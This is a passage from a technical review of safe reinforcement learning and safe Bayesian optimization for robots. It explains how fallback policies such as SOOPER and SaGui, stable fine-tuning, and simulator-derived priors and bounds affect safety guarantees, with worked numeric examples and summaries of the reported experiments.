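where $c_k$ is the cost the robot incurred at step $k$ and $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the fallback acts, and in the version with the safety proof it keeps control until the episode ends.

### One episode in numbers

For example, a small car might have a budget of 5 for an episode, and each time step outside the permitted area uses up 1. This example leaves out discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

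| Step | Cost so far | Expected cost of this action and then the fallback | Uncertainty penalty | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | Learner |
| 60 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 | Learner |
| 90 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | Learner |
| 91 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.4 | Fallback |

At step 91, the learner proposes cutting between a tyre and the edge of the arena, where the model has little data. The sum exceeds 5, so the fallback steers the car around the tyre instead.

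The switch comes in time because the sum of 4.5 tested at step 90 already included the amount the fallback would need if it took over immediately afterwards. If the model's uncertainty is realistic, switching at step 91 therefore keeps the expected total within budget. A simpler rule that waited until the car had used up its budget of 5 would leave nothing for the fallback, which might need another 1 or 2 to bring the car back.

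Without the uncertainty penalty, the sum at step 91 would have been 3.5 and the learner would have kept control. The fallback took over because the model's predictions were too uncertain to rule out the shortcut exceeding the budget, not because the model predicted that it would.

The theory requires a very large penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, six state variables, a confidence factor of 2, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and costs and a kernel of at most 1, for example, the formula for $\lambda$ gives about 6,800. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then add a penalty larger than the entire budget of 5. Engineers would have to use a much smaller $\lambda$, and the theorem would no longer apply to the robot, much as with the rules of thumb in SafeOpt.

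Wendl and colleagues tested several values of $\lambda$ on a simulated cart-pole. With larger values, the system satisfied its constraint consistently and lost little performance, while smaller values gave somewhat better performance.

### How the learner comes to need the fallback less

The switch protects the robot, but the learner learns nothing from it alone. SOOPER trains the learner in the simulated episodes, which end at any action that would trigger the switch. The learner then receives only a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback would earn from that point.

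Training discourages the switch to the fallback only where the learner can do better without it. Suppose the learner in the example earns 3 before it reaches the shortcut, and the fallback would earn another 4, so the simulated episode is worth 7. If a wider route that never triggers the switch earns 8, training moves the learner towards that route. If the wider route earns only 6, the learner keeps heading for the shortcut and lets the fallback finish.

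If the final reward were zero, the learner would avoid switching to the fallback even where the fallback is the best option, and if it were too high, the learner would seek the switch out. According to Wendl and colleagues, some earlier methods left this value for engineers to tune. SOOPER calculates it from the model as the lowest reward that any plausible version of the dynamics would give.

This also simplifies training. The learner faces an ordinary reward problem without a separate cost constraint, so standard reinforcement-learning software can solve it.

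Wendl and colleagues tested the idea by removing the early endings on the simulated cart-pole and race car. Costs then stayed high during training. With the early endings, costs fell and the robot needed the fallback less and less often. In another variant, they kept the switch on the robot but trained the learner with a conventional method for constrained problems. The robot still learned safely, but it learned more slowly and ended up performing worse.

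### Why exploration enlarges the set of usable policies

At first, the switch may interrupt even the best policy because the model is uncertain about where that policy goes. More data can reduce this uncertainty. If the penalty at step 91 fell from 1.9 to 0.7, the sum would be 4.2, and the learner could take the shortcut it had to abandon before.

A learner that pursued only reward might never collect the necessary data. Suppose the states near the shortcut are slow to drive through and earn little. The learner would stay away, the uncertainty would remain high, and the shortcut would stay closed. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus to the reward for visiting states where the model is uncertain:

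$$\tilde r(s,a) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward with the early endings built in. One part of the bonus encourages the learner to look for better behaviour, and the other to collect data that will let more policies pass the test. The switching rule counts the same uncertainty as a cost, so the learner approaches unfamiliar states, but the fallback takes over before the possible cost becomes too high.

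SafeOpt's expanders have a similar purpose, and several earlier reinforcement-learning methods devoted a separate first phase to this kind of exploration. On their project page, Wendl and colleagues point out that a robot can perform arbitrarily badly during such a phase because it ignores the task. SOOPER explores while working on the task.

The size of the bonus still needs tuning. On the simulated cart-pole, a small bonus left the learner stuck with too few usable policies, and a large one made it spend too much time exploring. The choice mattered less as the number of episodes grew.

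The fallback also limits how far the set of usable policies can grow. Suppose the car can drive safely at 3 m/s, but the fallback, which learned at low speed, would spend an expected six steps outside the permitted area if it took over at that speed. With a budget of 5, the switch would prevent the learner from ever driving at 3 m/s, however much data it collected. A better fallback can improve the final policy even if the robot rarely uses it.

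### The two theorems

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. It requires the following conditions:

- Random disturbances are independent from step to step and follow a Gaussian distribution.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, and engineers know limits on their slopes.
- Engineers know a bound on the complexity of the dynamics, similar to the bound $B$ in SafeOpt.
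- The real dynamics stay within the model's uncertainty range for every state and action throughout training.
- The fallback meets the budget from the usual starting states under all the dynamics that the algorithm initially considers plausible. From every state, it also incurs no more expected cost than the best safe policy would.

The first condition is probably the least worrying. Wendl and colleagues say that a broader class of noise would also work, and they tested noise that breaks this condition by adding random errors to the robot's commands. On a scale from −1 to 1, errors of up to 0.25 did not cause violations in their simulated tasks.

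The condition on the model's uncertainty is much harder to check on a robot. Like SPiDR's simulators, the neural networks can all make similar wrong predictions, and the robot then switches to the fallback too late or not at all. The fallback may also be unsafe if the sim-to-real gap is larger than engineers assumed, as discussed in the section on simulator errors in reinforcement learning.

The second half of the last condition affects performance more than safety. If the fallback sometimes incurs a higher cost than the best policy would, SOOPER approaches only the best policy among those that can still safely hand over to the fallback. The car that could not drive at 3 m/s is an example.

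The other theorem concerns *regret*, which is how much less reward the robot earns than the best safe policy would, added up over all episodes. After $N$ episodes, the regret is at most proportional to

$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, the average shortfall per episode would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so 100 times as many episodes would reduce it to a tenth. In reality $\Gamma$ grows, and the bound shows that the average shortfall vanishes only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than roughly $N^{1/7}$.

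This theorem also requires the best safe policy to stay strictly below the budget, and both that policy and the fallback to include some randomness. A fallback that occasionally tries different actions collects data about actions the best policy would take. But relying on this randomness introduces a large factor into the bound, about nine million for two commands between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the fallback's actions. The theorem shows that performance eventually improves, but engineers cannot use it to estimate how many episodes they need.

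### Simulated tasks with shifted dynamics

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER by moving policies between simulators. The five tasks included swinging up a pole on a cart, walking, moving a small robot between hazards, and driving the race car. They trained each fallback with SPiDR and then continued learning in a simulator with different dynamics. For example, they changed the cart-pole's pole length and motor strength. For the race car, they added tyre forces, as in the SPiDR tests.

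The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier safe-exploration algorithm that also uses a backup policy, and with two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and a primal-dual optimizer. All the methods started from the same policy. The two standard methods offer no safety guarantee during learning, but engineers would typically use them to fine-tune a policy.

SOOPER was the only method that met the constraint throughout training in all five tasks. In the tasks where other methods met the constraint, SOOPER performed at least as well as they did. Each cost figure is an average over 128 episodes, so the result concerns expected cost, and individual episodes may have exceeded the budget.

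The starting policy does not have to come from a simulator. In one navigation task, the team trained a fallback on two million recorded steps, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the budget. In another, SOOPER reached near-optimal performance from three fallbacks with different degrees of caution. It also learned to swing up the pole from camera images alone, using a fallback trained on images from a simulator with different dynamics.

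### The race car

The team ran the hardware test on the race car described at the beginning. Its controller chose a new steering and throttle command 60 times a second, and its fallback came from a simulator built from the car's physical equations.

The doubled reward and the satisfied constraint mentioned earlier are averages over five runs with different random seeds. The published curves show only the mean and its standard error, so they might not show a single run that briefly exceeded the budget. Even if none of the five runs did, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% per run, by the formula used earlier for clean trials.

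The researchers then repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on recorded data instead of in the simulator. The data consisted of 25,000 steps from the real car, or about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER improved on this fallback too and satisfied the constraint. But the car was using the simulator-trained policy when the data was recorded, so collecting it still required a policy that was safe enough to run.

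Both experiments used one small car on a soft obstacle course, with a person nearby to reset it. A violation that loses a few points on this course could destroy a heavier robot.

### A guide trained before the task is known

SOOPER's fallback can usually do the task, but cautiously. In *SaGui* (short for "safe guide"), engineers train the fallback before they know the task. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) use the guide-and-student arrangement that Zubia and colleagues later adopted, and show that one guide can support students with different tasks.

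The guide learns in a controlled environment that provides safety costs but no task reward. To stop it from standing still, Yang and colleagues reward it for moving as far as possible at each step and for varying its actions. A guide trained only to vary its actions was also safe, but it explored a smaller area, and students took longer to learn from it.

The student then learns the actual task, with an extra reward for actions the guide would be likely to choose. The weight of this reward rises when the student exceeds its cost budget and falls when the student is safe. In the most successful version, the guide takes over at the first positive cost, as in Zubia and colleagues' experiments.

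Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in three simulated navigation environments, with ten random seeds each. Only this version and a method with access to an expert on the target task stayed safe throughout training. A version that gradually reduced the guide's share of control did not keep the robot safe in the two harder environments. A year earlier, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) had claimed only that the method almost completely prevented violations.

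The same experiments also show why it helps to keep the fallback available. Two standard algorithms started from a policy pre-trained in the same environment with a different reward, then learned the new task without a guide. Pre-training did not make them safer and may have made them worse. The policy could lose its initial safe behaviour as training changed it.

SaGui's switch is simpler than SOOPER's because it needs no dynamics model or cost prediction. It works best when each cost is small compared with the budget. If the budget is 25 and each step in a danger zone has a cost of 1, the guide can take up to 24 more such steps to bring the robot back after the first one. If the first collision has a cost of 30, the budget is already exceeded when the guide takes over. The switch can also come too early, since a single step in a danger zone near the start of a 1,000-step episode gives the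 guide control of almost all the rest, even though the student could have continued well within the budget.

Yang and colleagues assume that a policy accumulates the same cost in the environment where the guide learned as in the real task, and they warn that the guide may not be useful otherwise. They did not test SaGui on hardware. Even in the simplest environment, training took more than a million steps, which would mean over four and a half hours of continuous driving at 60 steps per second.

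### When stopping is the fallback

Some methods use an emergency stop instead of a fallback policy. Wendl and colleagues describe one of them, MASE, as relying on an action that can effectively "stop time" in any state. This is a reasonable approximation for a slow robot arm with strong brakes, but not for a fast car. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a car at 3 m/s needs 0.6 seconds to stop, during which it travels 92 cm and its controller makes about 37 more decisions. Stopping can itself cause a drone or balancing robot to crash.

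SOOPER can use braking as its fallback policy if it can estimate the cost of braking from each state, but another fallback may be more useful. Wendl and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task in which they had halved the size of the goal. One robot used a policy trained on the larger goal as its fallback. Another started learning from the same policy but braked when it became unsafe. Both met the constraint, but the robot that braked learned more slowly, probably because braking stops progress on the task, while the trained policy can keep moving towards the goal and collect useful data.

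The comparison also included two robots whose learners started from scratch, one with each kind of fallback. Neither learned the task within 200 episodes, so initializing the learner with the starting policy was at least as important as keeping that policy ready to take over.

| Method | When the fallback takes over | What engineers need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | When the cost so far and the cautious estimate of future cost reach the budget | A fallback policy and realistic model uncertainty | The model is confidently wrong |
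| SaGui | After the first positive cost | A guide that is as safe on the robot as in training | A single cost may already be unacceptable |
| Emergency stop | When the robot must avoid an unsafe action | A stop that works from every state | Fast or balancing robots cannot stop at once |

### Stable training without a fallback

A fallback limits the damage if the learner gets worse, but it would be better to prevent the decline. The simulation-to-online study by As and colleagues, described in the previous section, compared several ways to prevent it on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. The researchers used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm that stores and reuses past experience, so it needs less new data from the robot than methods that discard it.

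Several common defaults did harm:

| Common default | What happened | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Begin updating with no stored data | Performance dropped noticeably on the four-legged robot and the car | Keep earlier data, or first collect some with the unchanged policy |
| Update the policy as often as the critic, with the same learning rate | Training failed to improve the policy on any robot | Update the critic 20 times for each policy update, and lower the policy's learning rate |
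| Make one network update for each step of all the parallel simulators | The networks were badly undertrained with around 1,000 simulators | Make more updates until further ones add little |

The early collapse has two causes. The robot responds differently from the simulator, so even a familiar action in a familiar state leads to a different future reward. The robot also enters states that rarely occurred in the simulator. In a simulated test with slightly different car dynamics, As and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with the rewards the car earned. With standard SAC, the critic overestimated rewards for more of the data as performance fell, but most errors stayed near zero with the slower policy updates and stored data.

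Stored data helps by keeping the critic's training examples from changing all at once. At first, As and colleagues drew half of the examples from old data, then gradually moved to new data only. When the old data came from the simulator, they made this change over five episodes. Simulator data makes the first updates steadier, but it comes from the wrong dynamics, so keeping it permanently would limit what the critic can learn. Starting with a larger share of real data gave better performance but less stable training.

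If engineers have not kept the old data, they can run the starting policy without changing it and store what happens. The team did this for 20 episodes on the arm and five on each of the other two robots, though only those two needed it. Even with this data, training remained highly unstable when the policy and the critic kept changing at the same rate.

In simulation, the researchers reduced the policy's learning rate by a factor of 30. By the formula in the previous section, if each critic update leaves 90% of the error, combining this lower rate with 20 critic updates per policy update reduces the distortion in each policy update by a factor of about 220. With 1,250 critic updates after each episode, the policy still receives 62 small updates.

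Each experiment consisted of four training runs on the same robot, and the team reused data from earlier runs in each later one. Performance and reliability improved on all three robots as the data accumulated. Before continuing the training begun in simulation, the researchers also restored the internal state of the training software, including the slowly changing copy of the critic that helps stabilize its updates.

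These engineering results don't guarantee safety, because the training had no cost budget or automatic fallback. Slower updates make a sudden collapse less likely, but a policy can still learn to take more risks as it steadily improves at a task. Engineers can combine these training choices with a switch like SOOPER's, but neither study shows how well the combination would work.

### Warning signs during training

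Constant switching gives the learner little chance to improve. Engineers should look at the three parts of the sum separately. If the uncertainty penalty makes up most of the sum, the model needs more data or $\lambda$ is too large. If expected cost makes up most of it, the fallback may be too close to the budget, which they can check by running the fallback alone and comparing its measured cost with the prediction. If the switch occurs on the first step of every episode, the robot collects data only about the fallback's behaviour, so waiting for more episodes may not help.

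It is a good sign if switching becomes rarer over many episodes, as it did in SOOPER's simulated tests. Engineers should be suspicious if the switch never activates, even in the first episode. The learner may still be almost identical to the fallback, but the model may also be too confident. If the model gives a typical error of 1 cm for the car's next position while the measured errors are around 4 cm, the uncertainty penalty is only about a quarter of what it should be. Engineers can also trigger the switch deliberately at low speed to confirm that the software works and that the fallback can take over from states the learner visits.

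A drop in reward during the first few updates suggests that the critic's predictions are not yet accurate for the real robot. Engineers can confirm this by comparing predicted and measured reward. If the critic predicts 40 for episodes that earn 25, and the gap is growing, they should stop updating the policy, restore the starting version, and train the critic on more real data before trying again. In SOOPER, the same collapse may first appear as a sudden increase in switching to the fallback, because the fallback hides part of the drop in reward. Engineers should therefore record the learner's results separately from the fallback's.

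The cost added after each switch to the fallback is also worth recording separately. If SOOPER predicts that the fallback will add 1.5 on average but it repeatedly adds 4, SOOPER is switching too late, even if the total cost has stayed within the budget so far.

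## How simulator errors affect guarantees in controller tuning

SOOPER's fallback can still keep an episode safe after the learner proposes a bad action. SafeOpt, which tunes controller parameters by enlarging a known safe set, has no such fallback, so the robot runs the whole trial with the chosen setting. Whether that setting is safe depends on assumptions that engineers often take from a simulator.

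The safety proof for algorithms of this kind has three steps:

1. Every setting in the initial safe set, S0, truly satisfies every constraint.
2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the confidence bounds contain the true margins for all settings and all trials.
3. Any setting that the algorithm adds has a true margin at least as large as its lower bound, which is at least zero. The safe set therefore never gains an unsafe member.

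*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) proves safety for a recent algorithm in this way. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) traces the probabilistic safety claim to the second step, which in practice depends on the kernel, its calibration, and the assumptions about norm and noise.

| What the simulator supplies | Step that fails if it is wrong | When the robot is in danger |
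|---|---|---|
| S0 | 1 | In the first trial |
| Prior mean of the safety margin | 2 | When the algorithm tries settings with little real data nearby |
| Kernel, norm bound and noise level | 2 | During expansion, when the bounds are too narrow |
| Slope bound | 3 | During expansion, when the margin falls faster than the bound allows |

An error in S0 can persist because the original SafeOpt never lets the lower bound of a setting in S0 fall below the safety limit. Suppose such a setting has a true margin of −0.3, and the measurements give an interval from −0.4 to −0.2. The algorithm intersects this with its initial interval, which contains only values of zero or more, so the result is empty. The software should stop when this happens, because an empty interval means at least one assumption is false.

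### When the simulator supplies the prior mean

A Gaussian process needs a guess for settings that have no data nearby. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe shaping this initial model with prior information as one way to learn from very few trials. If $m(a)$ is the simulator's prediction of the margin, the prediction after $n$ real trials becomes

$$\mu_n(a) = m(a) + \mathbf{k}_n(a)\,(\mathbf{K}_n + s^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{y}_n - \mathbf{m}_n),$$

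where $\mathbf{m}_n$ lists the simulator's predictions for the tested settings. The real data now corrects the simulator, but far from the data the simulator's prediction stands unchanged.

Suppose the simulator predicts a margin of 1.0 at an untried setting, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a multiplier of 2, the lower bound is 0.4, so the algorithm classifies the setting as safe. But the true margin is −0.2, so the robot violates the constraint. With a prior mean of zero instead of the simulator's prediction, the lower bound would have been −0.6 and the robot would not have tried the setting.

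A real trial of a nearby setting may not correct the simulator's mistake in time. Suppose the simulator predicted 1.2 for a neighbouring setting, the robot measured only 0.7 with negligible noise, and the correlation between the two settings is 0.5. The algorithm lowers its prediction for the untried setting by half the discrepancy, to 0.75. But the trial also reduces the standard deviation of that prediction to 0.26, so the lower bound falls only to 0.23.

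| Prior mean | Lower bound before the nearby trial | Lower bound after it | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's prediction | 0.40 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| Zero | −0.60 | −0.17 | −0.20 |

Bottero and colleagues assume a prior mean of zero "without loss of generality", because engineers can subtract any fixed function from the margin and model the remainder. If engineers subtract the simulator's prediction, the remainder is the simulator's error, so $B$ must bound the norm of that error.

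A function's norm is at least its absolute value at any setting divided by the prior standard deviation there. In the example, the simulator is off by 1.2 at a setting where the prior standard deviation is 0.3, so the norm of its error is at least 1.2/0.3 = 4. A valid multiplier can't be smaller than $B$, so it must also be at least 4. With a multiplier of 4, the lower bound would have been −0.2, and the algorithm would have rejected the setting. By choosing 2, the engineers in effect assumed that the simulator was wrong by at most 0.6 at any setting with that standard deviation.

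A prior mean of zero is cautious only if zero is an unfavourable value. Suppose engineers model a drone's tracking error, where zero means perfect tracking and the limit is 0.2 m. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05 m and a multiplier of 2, the upper bound on the error at every untested setting is 0.1 m, so the algorithm classifies them all as safe before the first trial. Modelling the margin to the limit avoids this, because zero then means the drone is exactly at the limit.

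SafeAPT has the same risk because its safety model starts from simulated scores, but it reduces the risk by using the worst score from several simulators. If the worst simulated margin in the example were 0.5 instead of 1.0, the lower bound would be −0.1. Using the worst score helps only if at least one simulator models the physics that makes the setting dangerous.

Engineers can use the simulator more freely to predict performance than to predict safety. SafeOpt models the two separately, so an overly optimistic performance prediction wastes trials on mediocre settings but doesn't affect which settings count as safe. The exception is a task whose safety limit is a minimum level of performance, as in the first drone experiment. Removing candidates that fail in simulation doesn't reduce safety either. At worst, the robot never tries some good settings.

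### The norm bound that nobody can check

Even with a prior mean of zero, engineers need the norm bound to calculate a valid multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of this norm and found none that lets engineers derive an upper bound from realistic prior knowledge. For instance, function values at finitely many settings give only lower bounds on the norm, because the function may vary more between those settings.

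A simulator doesn't solve this problem. Engineers can evaluate the simulated margin at as many settings as they like, but the real margin may have a larger norm than the simulated one. A delay missing from the simulator can cause this, because the real margin drops steeply as the robot approaches an instability that the simulator lacks.

The usual shortcut, a constant multiplier, voids the guarantee. Engineers also cannot tune the multiplier by trial and error on the robot, because failed trials would be the violations they want to prevent.

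Fiedler and colleagues first tested how often a multiplier of 2 gives invalid bounds. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each function, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, the true function left the bounds somewhere in 27% of cases. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the multiplier worked much better for some functions than for others. All the measurements came from one quarter of the input range, so the experiment partly tested extrapolation.

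They then compared several versions of the algorithm on 100 functions, again with a norm of 10. Each version made 10,000 runs of 20 trials per function. Performance in the table is the value of the recommended setting above the safety limit, as a percentage of the best possible value.

| Basis for safety | Average share of runs with a violation | Share for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
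|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Slope and noise limits only (LoSBO) | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The 2,862 unsafe runs described earlier were for the worst of these functions. The average was about one unsafe run in 25, but an engineer with a single robot cannot tell whether its margin resembles an average function or the worst one.

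Engineers cannot simply guess high when setting the norm bound. A bound of 20, twice the correct value, stopped more than two thirds of the runs from getting started, compared with almost a third at the correct value.

A wrong kernel can cause violations even when the norm bound is correct. In another test, the researchers assumed a lengthscale four times the true one, so the algorithm generalized too far from each measurement. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, so at least one figure must be wrong. Both are far above the 1% limit the algorithm was supposed to guarantee.

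A lengthscale five times too short reduced performance instead. Choosing the wrong type of kernel with the right lengthscale made almost no difference. The lengthscale is therefore the main concern when an engineer fits the kernel to simulated data. It will be too long if the simulator makes the margin look smoother than it is.

### Safety from slope and noise limits

LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. After measuring a margin $y$ at setting $a$, it approves a new setting $a'$ only if

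$$y - E - L\|a-a'\| \geq 0.$$

Here $E$ is the limit on measurement error and $L$ is the slope bound. This is SafeOpt's slope test with $y-E$ as the lower bound, so safety is certain if S0, $E$ and $L$ are correct. A simulator can therefore supply the prior mean, kernel and multiplier without affecting safety.

Because of this separation, SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best reachable setting no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they did not see this in their experiments.

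The table shows no safety violations for LoSBO, but this result was certain in advance because the team calculated the slope bound from the test functions and knew the exact limit on the noise. The team also chose every starting point from the same safe region as the best setting. The experiment shows that LoSBO can search efficiently under these conditions, but it doesn't show that engineers can find a correct slope bound for a robot.

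*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests taking this bound from a high-fidelity simulation, but the resulting bound can easily be too low. For example, suppose the steepest slope in a simulator without delay is 2, while the real margin falls with a slope of up to 4 near an instability. After a measurement of 0.6 with an error limit of 0.1, LoSBO approves settings up to 0.25 away. The real margin there could be as low as 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5.

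Gaussian noise has no hard limit, so if engineers set the noise limit $E$ to two standard deviations, about 2.3% of measurements will overstate the margin by more than $E$. They also can't estimate $E$ from simulated sensors that have no noise. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set $E$ to twice the true noise limit to avoid false alarms. At the edge of the safe set, noise can push the measurement of a safe setting below the safety limit, which might trigger an expensive emergency stop. In the example, doubling $E$ from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the approved distance from 0.25 to 0.2.

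Researchers disagree about whether a slope bound is a better basis for safety guarantees than a norm bound. Bottero and colleagues call the slope bound a difficult tuning parameter and remove it from their algorithm, so safety depends on the kernel and the norm bound. Tokmak and colleagues consider the slope bound easier to interpret than the norm bound but usually just as unknown. Its main advantage is that engineers can discuss it in physical terms. For example, they may have evidence that raising a gain by 10% cannot change a drone's peak rotation by more than 0.05 rad/s, but they can't argue about a norm in this way.

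A cautious slope bound can slow progress. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several constraints and tests it on a simulated vehicle controller with up to three parameters. For one constraint, the slope bound was 10 and the error limit was 0.1. With a measured margin of 0.6, the method would therefore approve only settings within 0.05 of the measured one, a quarter of the model's lengthscale. Tuning all three parameters still produced better controllers than tuning fewer.

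### Bounds from randomly generated functions

The 2026 method of Tokmak and colleagues, which tuned a Furuta pendulum without a violation, takes its bounds from many random functions that fit the measurements, rather than from a norm bound or a slope bound. Engineers describe the kind of function they expect by choosing a set of basic shapes and a probability distribution for how much of each to include. The algorithm draws each function from this distribution, along with a random set of measurement errors. It then changes the function's coefficients as little as possible so that the function matches the real measurements minus the errors. The lowest and highest values of all these functions form a band.

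The guarantee comes from treating the true function as one more draw from the same distribution as the generated functions. If only a few of the generated functions touch the edge of the band, a new draw is unlikely to go beyond it. In an example with 1,000 settings, a general formula required 21,338 generated functions. Counting the functions that actually touched the edge reduced the number needed for the band to 674, of which 28 touched it, although the algorithm generated 1,877 in total. The true function then has at most a 10% chance of leaving the band, and there is at most a 0.1% chance that this limit is wrong because of random sampling.

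On the pendulum, the algorithm chose among 10,201 pairs of gains, spaced 0.01 apart along each axis. The team set the lengthscale to 0.01, so each measurement mainly affected predictions for neighbouring pairs. This cautious setting may have contributed as much to the lack of failures as the new bounds did. If the bounds failed independently in 10% of trials, the most the guarantee allows, the chance of at least one failure in 20 trials would be 88%.

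The method still assumes that S0 is safe, that engineers know the distribution of the measurement noise and, most importantly, that the true function comes from the distribution they chose. This chosen distribution replaces a number that nobody can derive, but nobody can verify that the choice is correct. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

Their theory allows any distribution from which the algorithm can draw functions, so engineers could generate the functions with a randomized simulator. The result would then depend on whether the real robot resembles a random draw from those simulators. If every simulator omits the same delay, all the generated functions may remain safe at gains that make the real robot unstable. Generating more functions would make the estimate of the band more precise but would not correct the error caused by the missing delay.

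### Choosing between a simulation and a real trial

Some algorithms keep using the simulator during tuning. Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, tuned two weights of an LQR controller for a cart-pole, using a simulator from the manufacturer. They split the real cost of a controller with parameters $a$ into a simulated part and an error,

$$J(a) = J_{\text{sim}}(a) + J_{\text{err}}(a),$$

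and modelled each with its own Gaussian process. A simulation provides information about the first part only, while a real trial provides information about the sum. Before each evaluation, the algorithm estimated how much either option would teach it about the location of the best controller, and divided this by the time required. A simulation took 1 second and a real trial 30.

In ten tuning runs, the algorithm needed an average of 2.7 real trials and 11.9 simulations, compared with 3.5 real trials for a version without the simulator. Its final controllers had a 33% lower cost on average. Much of this difference probably comes from the four runs in which the version without the simulator failed to find a stable controller.

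The algorithm was not designed to avoid unsafe trials. When a controller violated a safety limit, a stable but poorly performing controller took over, and the team recorded a fixed high cost for the trial. Simulator error could therefore cause unstable trials as well as extra ones. This was acceptable in the experiment because the cart-pole could tolerate instability.

The model itself was conservative, though. Its prior mean for the real cost was 0.06, the penalty for an unstable controller, so it predicted instability until data indicated otherwise. It also included a large error term. With the chosen variances, the simulated part accounts for only 4% of the prior variance in the real cost.

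Under such a model, a good simulated result does little to certify a controller as safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller counts as safe if its cost is below 0.05. A simulated cost of 0.02 would lower the predicted real cost from 0.06 to 0.04, but the standard deviation would remain almost 0.02. An upper bound two standard deviations above the prediction would then be about 0.08, which is over the limit. The simulation would make this controller a promising candidate but would not certify it. This caution was appropriate in the tuning run that the team plotted, because the simulated costs were systematically lower than the real ones.

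### Learning how far to trust the simulator

*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2023) uses simulated data to help decide what is safe to test. It models the real system and its simulators with a single Gaussian process, in which a correlation matrix determines how strongly simulated results affect predictions for the real system.

Overestimating the correlation between simulated and real margins can make an unsafe setting look safe. Suppose both margins have a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 1, and the simulator gives a margin of 1.0. If the correlation is $\rho$, the predicted real margin is $\rho$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

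| Assumed correlation | Predicted real margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound with a multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | −1.23 |

Any assumed correlation above about 0.89 would approve the setting without a real trial nearby.

Lübsen and colleagues therefore avoid relying on a single estimate of the correlation. They calculate which correlations remain plausible given the data and widen the confidence bounds to cover a set of them that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. The new multiplier is

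$$\sqrt{\bar\beta} = \lambda\,\frac{2\|\mathbf{y}\|}{\sigma} + \gamma \max_{\Sigma}\sqrt{\beta(\Sigma)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ contains all the measurements, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Sigma$ runs over the plausible correlation matrices. The factors $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are at least 1 and grow as the range of plausible correlations widens.

This protection can be very conservative. With ten measurements of 1.0 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the first term alone is at least 63, whereas the drone experiments used a multiplier of 2. Lübsen and colleagues report that their method speeds up optimization considerably if the additional models are accurate enough, but they tested it only in simulation.

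If the plausible set includes the true correlation and the rest of the model is right, a poor simulator only makes tuning less efficient. However, the theorem assumes that the true functions are random draws from the model, with one correlation for each pair of sources across all settings. A simulator may be accurate at low gains and badly wrong at high gains, where delay matters. Since the first real trials take place at low gains, the algorithm could infer that the simulator is reliable and then rely on it at high gains, where its errors would affect safety too.

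### Priors learned from earlier tasks

*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* by Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) and *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) both concern transferring knowledge from earlier tasks to a new one. In meta-learning a prior, an algorithm learns the prior's mean and kernel from data on related tasks, so engineers do not have to choose them by hand. The earlier tasks might be other robots, other loads or different versions of a simulator.

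Such a prior can capture how steeply margins usually change and how much they differ between robots. But the new robot must resemble the systems in the earlier tasks. If those were all simulators without delay, the learned kernel could be too smooth, and the algorithm would generalize too far, as in Fiedler and colleagues' test with the long lengthscale. This error compromises safety when the learned prior determines the confidence bounds, but it can only make the search less efficient when a separate rule, such as LoSBO's, decides which settings are safe.

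Engineers can test a learned prior on tasks they kept out of its training. The number of tasks matters more than the number of measurements. By the formula for clean trials, if the bounds hold on ten such tasks, they could still fail on up to 26% of new ones. That limit applies only if the new robot's task comes from the same population as the test tasks.

### Checks before each expansion

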